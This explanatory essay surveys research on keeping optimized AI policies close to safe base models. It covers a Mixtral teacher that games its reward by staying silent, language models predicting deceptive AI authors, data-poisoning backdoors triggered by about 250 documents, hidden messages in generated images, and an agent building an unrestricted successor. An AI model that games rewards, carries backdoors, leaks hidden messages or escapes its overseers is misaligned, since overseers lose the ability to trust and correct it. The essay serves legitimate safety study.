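### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they appear in it, so the simplest new event takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues ask the reader to compare the simplest new event of the past month with the simplest new event of their second month of life. The recent one is only slightly more complicated.

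They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step number *T* arrives". After a million steps, the arrival of step 10<sup>9</sup> is still to come and takes very little code to describe. After 10<sup>9</sup> steps, the same is true of step 10<sup>100</sup>.

This result may count events far beyond any real agent's lifetime, since no agent will reach step 10<sup>100</sup>. As more practical evidence, Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

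### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model can be exploited in this way. An agent played a teacher talking to a student. Both the student and the base policy were Mixtral, an open language model, without any fine-tuning. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

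The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. Either the agent found a high-scoring strategy whose rewards outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They then built the policy network so that its KL divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, it couldn't make every reply empty, but it used almost its whole budget moving in that direction. Most of the budget went to the first few replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the budget.

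GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. This happened even though the average divergence per token halved, which might be expected to bring the teacher closer to normal behaviour.

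A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a pattern that the base produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model of them. They didn't measure this, however, and web pages may contain transcripts with missing lines, in which case Mixtral could have been copying its data accurately.

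The experiment also leaves an important part of the theory untested. In the theorem, the harmful policy is easy to describe because "maximize the score" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple regardless of the score. The experiment therefore shows that an optimizer can push a language model into simple behaviour with a small KL divergence, but not that it can do the same for high-scoring behaviour of any complexity.

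### How realistic is the theorem?

An obvious objection is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. It considers every possible program, including those that start pursuing the score after some arbitrary event, whereas a trained network may give such possibilities almost no weight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that Solomonoff induction idealizes very careful, open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about learners that become more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

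The size of Δ is another problem. Cohen and colleagues call its fixed part small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But in an ordinary programming language, these could easily take 1,000 bits, which would allow a KL divergence of up to 693 nats. We could then conclude little from the theorem about a budget of 10 or 20 nats. The true divergence could still be much lower than the bound, as the silent teacher example suggests for one very simple policy. The theorem is therefore better evidence that more data won't fix the problem than evidence of which budgets are safe.

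The copy may not be dangerous by itself. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. But if the copy opens the valve 1% of the time, an optimizer restricted to stay near it may open the valve every time.

### Plausibility depends on context

A language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. Suppose a harmful action has a probability of 10% after one input in every 100,000, and practically zero after the others. Its average probability is one in a million, so a test on ordinary inputs will probably miss it. But after that one input, a ratio cap of 10 allows the action every time. Anyone who can choose the input can look for one like this.

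If only one document in a billion begins the way a prompt does, a continuation can be up to a billion times as likely after that prompt as it is overall. A cap on how far the optimizer moves from the base doesn't limit this increase, because the cap is measured from the base after the prompt has shifted it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example of how a small change to a prompt can change a model's output. A version of GPT-3.5 given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" continued with an article explaining that no single solution exists. Given the heading of a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model instead wrote the introduction to a report presenting a full solution.

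Unfamiliar inputs can cause the same trouble without anyone intending it. A model trained on doctors' past decisions has no data on a new disease, so its probabilities for those cases depend on how the network happens to generalize and may have little to do with what the doctors would do.

An agent can also change the context through its own actions. The silent teacher's first few empty replies made further silence likely under the base distribution. A real teacher who had said nothing three times would probably notice and start talking, but the model mostly continues the pattern.

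### Selecting the wrong author

A model trained on web text has learned to predict many kinds of author, both careful and careless. Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests building a base distribution by prompting such a model with a description of a good person who wants to do the task. But someone who only believes they are good fits this description too. Describing the person as extremely capable improves the results but raises the risk, because capable people can do more damage.

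Selecting for high scores adds another risk. With a little selection, the output might come from a good biologist on their best day. With more selection, it might come from a biologist more capable than any living one, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model assigns 99.9% of its probability to careful human authors and 0.1% to dangerous authors, whose answers get a top score half the time. The table shows how many of the top-scoring answers come from dangerous authors as the task gets harder for people.

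| Chance that a careful human gets a top score | Share of top-scoring answers from dangerous authors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 98% |

The base is 99.9% safe in every row. The score is evidence about the author, and on a hard enough task it suggests that the author is the dangerous one.

Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by people. By 2022, the strongest games came from computers, so a model asked for such a game should predict a computer's moves. The same will happen with other kinds of work as AI improves and AI systems write more of the text online. Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of conditioning a model, so the problem applies to it as well as to prompting and sampling.

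Their most worrying case is a request for something people are very unlikely to produce soon, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. The most likely source of text that looks like such a solution might be a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers. The training data doesn't need to contain examples of such an AI, because the model only has to represent the possibility. The model doesn't have to be superhuman either, since even a person doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence wouldn't be a safe adviser.

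Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend conditioning models to predict what humans would write, not what AI systems would write, for example by labelling training documents with their true date and web address. A developer could then ask for text from a particular date and website. But if almost no human could do the task, the model may give less weight to the label than to the answer itself, which suggests that an AI wrote it.

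One reader of Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an unrestricted optimizer when the training distribution is in fact safe and the task doesn't need much selection, and that they were never meant to make a language model safer. On this view, whether the training distribution is safe matters more than the trade-off between power and safety. The two points are compatible, since the table shows that a very small unsafe part of the distribution matters only when selection is strong.

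These arguments assume that a language model works roughly as a predictor of authors and their circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues list several other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, and are unsure how well their picture fits models trained on human feedback. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues for a similar picture of current assistants, in which models learn to simulate many characters during *pretraining*, the first stage of training on general text, and later training selects and refines one of them.

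Some evidence about models' internal states fits this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of activity that correspond to character traits and that researchers can use to strengthen or weaken those traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and most of their effect survived later training. However, the study covered only four traits, and a trait is much simpler than an author.

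### What the training data teach

If the base inherits its characters from pretraining, developers might improve it by changing the text it learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model then answered questions as an AI assistant, choosing between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had generated training documents about situations similar to those in some of the questions, and held out the other questions.

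| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training data. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and only the good examples' effect carried over to the held-out questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text may partly reflect a small model's confusion rather than an inclination to misbehave.

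The differences shrank after further training as an assistant but didn't disappear. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train to avoid bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

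Even the best of these models would be a poor base for strong optimization. If harmful actions have a base probability of 6% and score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 selects only harmful actions.

It is less clear when developers should add the good examples. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After assistant training, the models made harmful choices 15.2% of the time with late addition and 13.2% with addition throughout. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their training documents, and these comments judged the text by a written set of values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, adding them from the start of pretraining beat adding them at the end by about 4 percentage points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one. Adding them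 at the end was enough for the models to resist manipulative prompts. The two studies used different interventions and tests, so their results don't directly conflict, but Minder and colleagues' results suggest that late additions may not generalize as far.

Pretraining may also affect *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared models before and after such training. On its two larger sets of questions, 60% to 85% of the misaligned models had scores that correlated significantly with those of the original model. But different training data led to different scores, so the original model's tendencies didn't fully determine the outcome. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much bad behaviour the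 pretraining data contained. For harder tasks, bad behaviour seemed to spread to other areas only if the pretraining data had included it. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Poisoned data

An attacker can also add harmful documents to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. This is called a *backdoor*, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

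It took about 250 poisoned documents to create the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

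A backdoor is an extreme case of dependence on context. The triggered behaviour may have a probability far below one in a million when averaged over ordinary inputs, yet be close to certain once the trigger appears. Even plain imitation of the base distribution will then produce it. Testing is unlikely to find the behaviour unless the tester knows the trigger.

Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. How long the backdoor lasted depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned documents into the data, in ways they couldn't yet explain. They didn't test models larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than carrying out a harmful plan, so more complex backdoors may need more poisoned documents.

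## Asking for help, calibration and agreement between models

A learned base distribution is most dangerous where its estimates are uncertain, because an optimizer can turn a small mistaken probability into a large one. Most proposed fixes make the system stop in those cases and ask a person, hand over control or decline to answer. Conformal policy control instead uses data from a safe policy to calculate how much optimization to allow.

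### The lowest credible probability

An ordinary learned copy of a person averages over many models of that person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace the average with a minimum. Their *pessimistic imitator* gives each model a weight, which is the model's probability given what the person, or *demonstrator*, has done so far. At each step, it does the following:

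1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model only if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
3. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

In this example with three models and α = 0.1, the imitator drops model C because its weight, 0.05, is less than a tenth of the total.

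| | Weight | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Ordinary average | | 0.64 | 0.295 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose action 3 is harmful and scores highest, and the demonstrator would never take it. An optimizer with a ratio cap of 10 could take this action 65% of the time if the base were the ordinary average, but never if the base were the pessimistic imitator.

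This protection holds whenever the demonstrator's true policy is among the kept models. The minimum is then no higher than the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Write ν(*x*) for the imitator's probability, μ(*x*) for the demonstrator's and π(*x*) for the optimizer's. Since ν(*x*) ≤ μ(*x*), the log-ratio ln(π(*x*)/ν(*x*)) is at least ln(π(*x*)/μ(*x*)) for every action, and so

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

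A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real person. This isn't guaranteed with an ordinary copy, as the valve example showed. The same argument works for a ratio cap, because π(*x*) ≤ *k* × ν(*x*) implies π(*x*) ≤ *k* × μ(*x*).

The imitator's probabilities for actions can sum to less than 1, so an optimizer that always acts may be unable to stay close to it. In the example they sum to 0.9, so every such optimizer is at least 0.1 nats from the imitator. If the kept models disagree completely, the distance is infinite. Cohen and colleagues, who proposed this imitator to fix the problem shown by their negative theorem, therefore let the optimizer ask for help or refuse to act.

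### How quickly the questions stop

A smaller α keeps more models, so the imitator asks for help more often. With α = 0.05 in the example, model C stays, the minimum becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0), and the imitator asks 60% of the time. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true model. The chance that it ever does is at most α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's starting weight, so α has to be well below *w*, which nobody knows exactly.

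Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of asking at step *t* and there are *A* possible actions, then over the imitator's whole life

expected Σ θ<sub>*t*</sub>³ ≤ (*A*/α³) × (24/*w* + 12).

The imitator can keep asking questions forever even if the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite. If the probability of asking at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop completely.

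They tested the imitator on a small simulated problem. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The answers are partly random, and a client leaves once the recommendations look more than 100 times likelier under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. This is far better than the theorem guarantees, since its limit for this problem is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> if all the models started with equal weight.

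The proof is also weak for events that the demonstrator would rarely cause. The bound for these events shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of causing them, much more slowly than under a ratio cap. Events that the demonstrator would never cause stay impossible as long as the true model is kept.

All these results assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models. This is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The exact method is also far too slow for realistic sets of models, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues described efficient approximation of the imitator as an open question. They suggested that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of models the method keeps, but were reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the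 relevant possibilities.

### Learning about traps from an advisor

Copying a person limits an agent to roughly what that person does. Other proposals let the agent pursue reward and rely on a person mainly to avoid *traps*, situations that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve.

Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is zero forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely by itself. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can *delegate* a choice to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with probability above some ε, but can otherwise be mediocre.

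The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to their current probabilities and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If not, it delegates to the advisor. In the example above, one delegation is enough. If the advisor takes the first action, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that the first action leads to the trap.

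The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate forever. But with *N* hypotheses, the chance of discarding the true one can be as high as about η*N*, and the agent could then enter a trap.

Let *H* be roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. With suitable settings, its total loss compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to *H*<sup>3/4</sup>, and the number of delegations typically grows no faster than *H*<sup>1/4</sup>. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on delegations typically rises about tenfold and the bound on average loss per step falls about tenfold. The bound on total loss also grows roughly as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of hypotheses, so 100 times as many hypotheses make it about 1,000 times larger. Kosoy's analysis covers only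 finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

### Avoiding what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can handle an infinite list of world models and environments where no situation ever recurs exactly. The agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Its pessimism applies to whole world models rather than to the values of particular actions, as in offline learning.

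The agent defers to a *mentor*, a person or policy known to be safe, if the agent's worst-case value is zero. It also draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor would do better in that world by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero, but they don't show how fast.

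They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. The argument has three steps:

1. For any event that hasn't happened yet, there is a world model that matches the real world until the event and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
2. Past data can't count against this model relative to the true one, because the two have made identical predictions so far. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it.
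3. Causing the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

Nobody has to identify the event in advance, but a program must be able to recognize it within the time and memory limits set for the agent's world models. The negative theorem about learned copies uses almost the same construction, a program that behaves normally until something new happens. Such programs give dangerous actions extra probability when a learner averages over models, but lead the learner to avoid those actions when it plans for the worst case.

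The theorem can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world model starts with a weight of 1%, and the model with the disastrous ending starts with a millionth of that weight. To guarantee a 99% chance that the agent never causes the disaster first, β must be 0.9999999999.

The guarantee also doesn't keep the agent close to the mentor's ordinary behaviour. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but an agent could learn to favour a harmful action that the mentor sometimes takes.

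### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from a simpler agent. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs also allow a very bad reward of −*L*, which it never receives. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from trying something new and much to lose.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments. If its best expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands that step to a mentor. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −*L* forever is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, for periods that slowly get longer, so that it can learn from mentors who know better strategies. The chance of starting such a period at step *t* is *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>.

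The share of steps that mentors control approaches zero, but this can take a very long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% of the time after a trillion.

The agent's expected future reward is close to or above the best mentor's on all but about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> of the first *T* steps. More exactly, the exponent can be any number above 2/3. Cohen and Hutter's result had no such convergence rate. However, the constants grow with *L*. With *L* = 999, one term in the bound on the total squared shortfall is 6 million × *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The total can't exceed *T*, so the bound is uninformative until about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> steps.

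The safety theorem says that the optimizing part of the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if

*L* ≥ 2<sup>*K* + *C*</sup>.

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that can determine from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards whether the event has just happened. *C* is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give. A larger *L* makes the agent wait for more precedents. If *L* is 1,000 times the required minimum, the optimizing part can't cause the event until it has happened 36 times.

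The guarantee covers only events of *low complexity*, those that a short program can recognize. Each extra bit in that program doubles the *L* required, so an event that takes a 1,000-bit program to recognize needs an *L* above 10<sup>301</sup>. A short program might recognize a blocked shutdown command but not a harm that depends on many details of what people value. The theorem also excludes events that no program can reliably recognize.

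The exact agent isn't computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations to future work. They also note that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it can't produce a simply described result that none of its mentors could achieve. They add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

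### Choosing a cap for a stated level of risk

The mentor methods need someone on call. Conformal policy control, the method Prinster and colleagues use to choose a cap from a safe policy's records, does not. Once the user has stated an acceptable average risk α, such as breaking a rule in 10% of cases, it works as follows:

1. Run the safe policy and record its actions and any violations.
2. Train an optimized policy by any method.
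3. For a given limit β, reduce the optimized policy's probability for each action to at most β times the safe policy's, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
4. Estimate this policy's risk by reweighting the safe policy's records. As a margin for error, add one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome.
5. Start from a very small β, which gives the safe policy itself, and raise it until the estimated risk would exceed α. Use the last value that passed.

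Suppose a safe policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the third breaks the rule. An optimized policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 2, the limited values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02. Rescaling raises the third to 9.1%. This makes the third action about nine times as likely as under the safe policy, not twice, because β limits the values before they are rescaled. If the user accepts a 10% risk, the largest permitted β is about 2.2, ignoring the margin in step 4.

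The guarantee is that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε,

where *B* is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β tends to change, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. With α = 0.1, *B* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed limit is 14.5%, not 10%.

The proof assumes that the safe policy's risk is at most α, that the policies' action probabilities are known, and that the kinds of situation the system meets don't change. It also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the working algorithm approximates them. The limit applies to the average over situations and datasets, so a medical system could meet a 10% limit overall while failing half the time for one group of patients.

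Prinster and colleagues report three experiments:

- *Medical answers.* The first tested a related method for setting a confidence threshold, not policy control itself. It removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. The share of false claims among those that remained stayed at or below each target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
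- *Choosing training data.* A learner picked informative examples from three datasets while trying to avoid ones that an artificial rule marked as infeasible. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without control.
- *Designing sequences.* A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols in a task that imitates molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Risk limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

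Limits of 20% or 60% on the risk of a disaster would be far too loose, but the imaginary record in step 4 makes very low limits hard to certify. With 99 equally weighted real records, the imaginary one alone adds one percentage point to the estimated risk.

### Agreement between several models

A model can cause harm by hiding a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, and with some techniques no practical inspection of the image can reveal it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares how likely several models are to produce the same output. An honest model gives a particular image almost no probability, while a model hiding a message in it may give it a high probability.

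Their algorithm uses *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. It runs for at most *R* rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that every model gives this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If no round accepts an output, *abstain*, which means returning nothing.

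With three models and *s* = 2, an output to which the models assign probabilities of 0.008, 0.009 and 0.01 has a 94% chance of acceptance. If a malicious model assigns an output a probability of 0.3 and the two honest models assign it one in a billion, its chance of acceptance is about one in 100 million.

In each round, the probability of returning a particular output equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models give it. This is at most its average probability under the *s* safest models. Over *R* rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of those models. This works like a ratio cap of *R* relative to the safest models' average, except that nobody needs to know which models are safest. With *s* = 1, the algorithm uses the lowest probability any model gives, much like the pessimistic imitator, but a single malicious model can then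 force it to abstain every time.

The drawback is that the method may abstain, and how often it does depends on how much the safe models *overlap*. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires *R* = 44, which allows the risk to grow 44-fold. Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, because there are so many ways to say the same thing. High overlap is much easier to achieve on yes-or-no decisions or tightly specified answers.

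In a small test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two honest sources were the same model, and so overlapped completely, and because the malicious source put all its probability on a single image for each prompt. With only 30 trials, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

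*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less often. In one version, the program stores rejected outputs and, if every round fails, flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return a rejected output. But the proof above doesn't cover outputs that failed the agreement test. If the honest models share no outputs, the program could return one from the malicious model.

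Consensus sampling offers no protection against flaws that all the models share. If all three models give the same harmful answer 5% of the time, the sampler also returns it 5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. But models from different companies may learn from the same web pages, so a few hundred poisoned documents might reach several of them.

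The guarantee covers one response at a time. A response can leak at most log<sub>2</sub>(*R* + 1) bits of a secret, which is 2 bits when *R* = 3. The card numbers in the image test took 67 bits, so 34 responses could in principle reveal one.

### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What it takes on trust | What it does when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic imitator | A safe demonstrator whose true policy is among the models | Asks the demonstrator |
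| Delegative reinforcement learning | An advisor who avoids traps, and a finite list that includes the truth | Delegates to the advisor |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | A mentor who never causes the disaster, and a set of models that includes the real world | Avoids the action or defers |
| Golden Handcuffs | Mentors who never cause the disaster, and a computable world | Hands over control |
| Conformal policy control | A policy with acceptable risk, and situations that stay much the same | Stays closer to the safe policy |
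| Consensus sampling | At least *s* safe models for the prompt in question | Abstains |

The first four methods mainly address errors in what the agent has learned, so they offer little protection against harm the trusted person does. If a hospital's doctors regularly send patients home too early, the pessimistic imitator can learn to do the same, and asking the doctors won't correct the mistake. Conformal policy control could limit early discharges, but only if the hospital records them as violations. Consensus sampling could reject them if enough of the models had learned from better hospitals.

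Asking for help also has to be safe. A car approaching a junction, unlike a travel agency, may not have time to wait for an answer. The person who takes over may also face a situation they would never have got into themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own agent, because each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. A mentor who is reliable when in charge from the start may be much less reliable when an agent hands over control halfway through an emergency.
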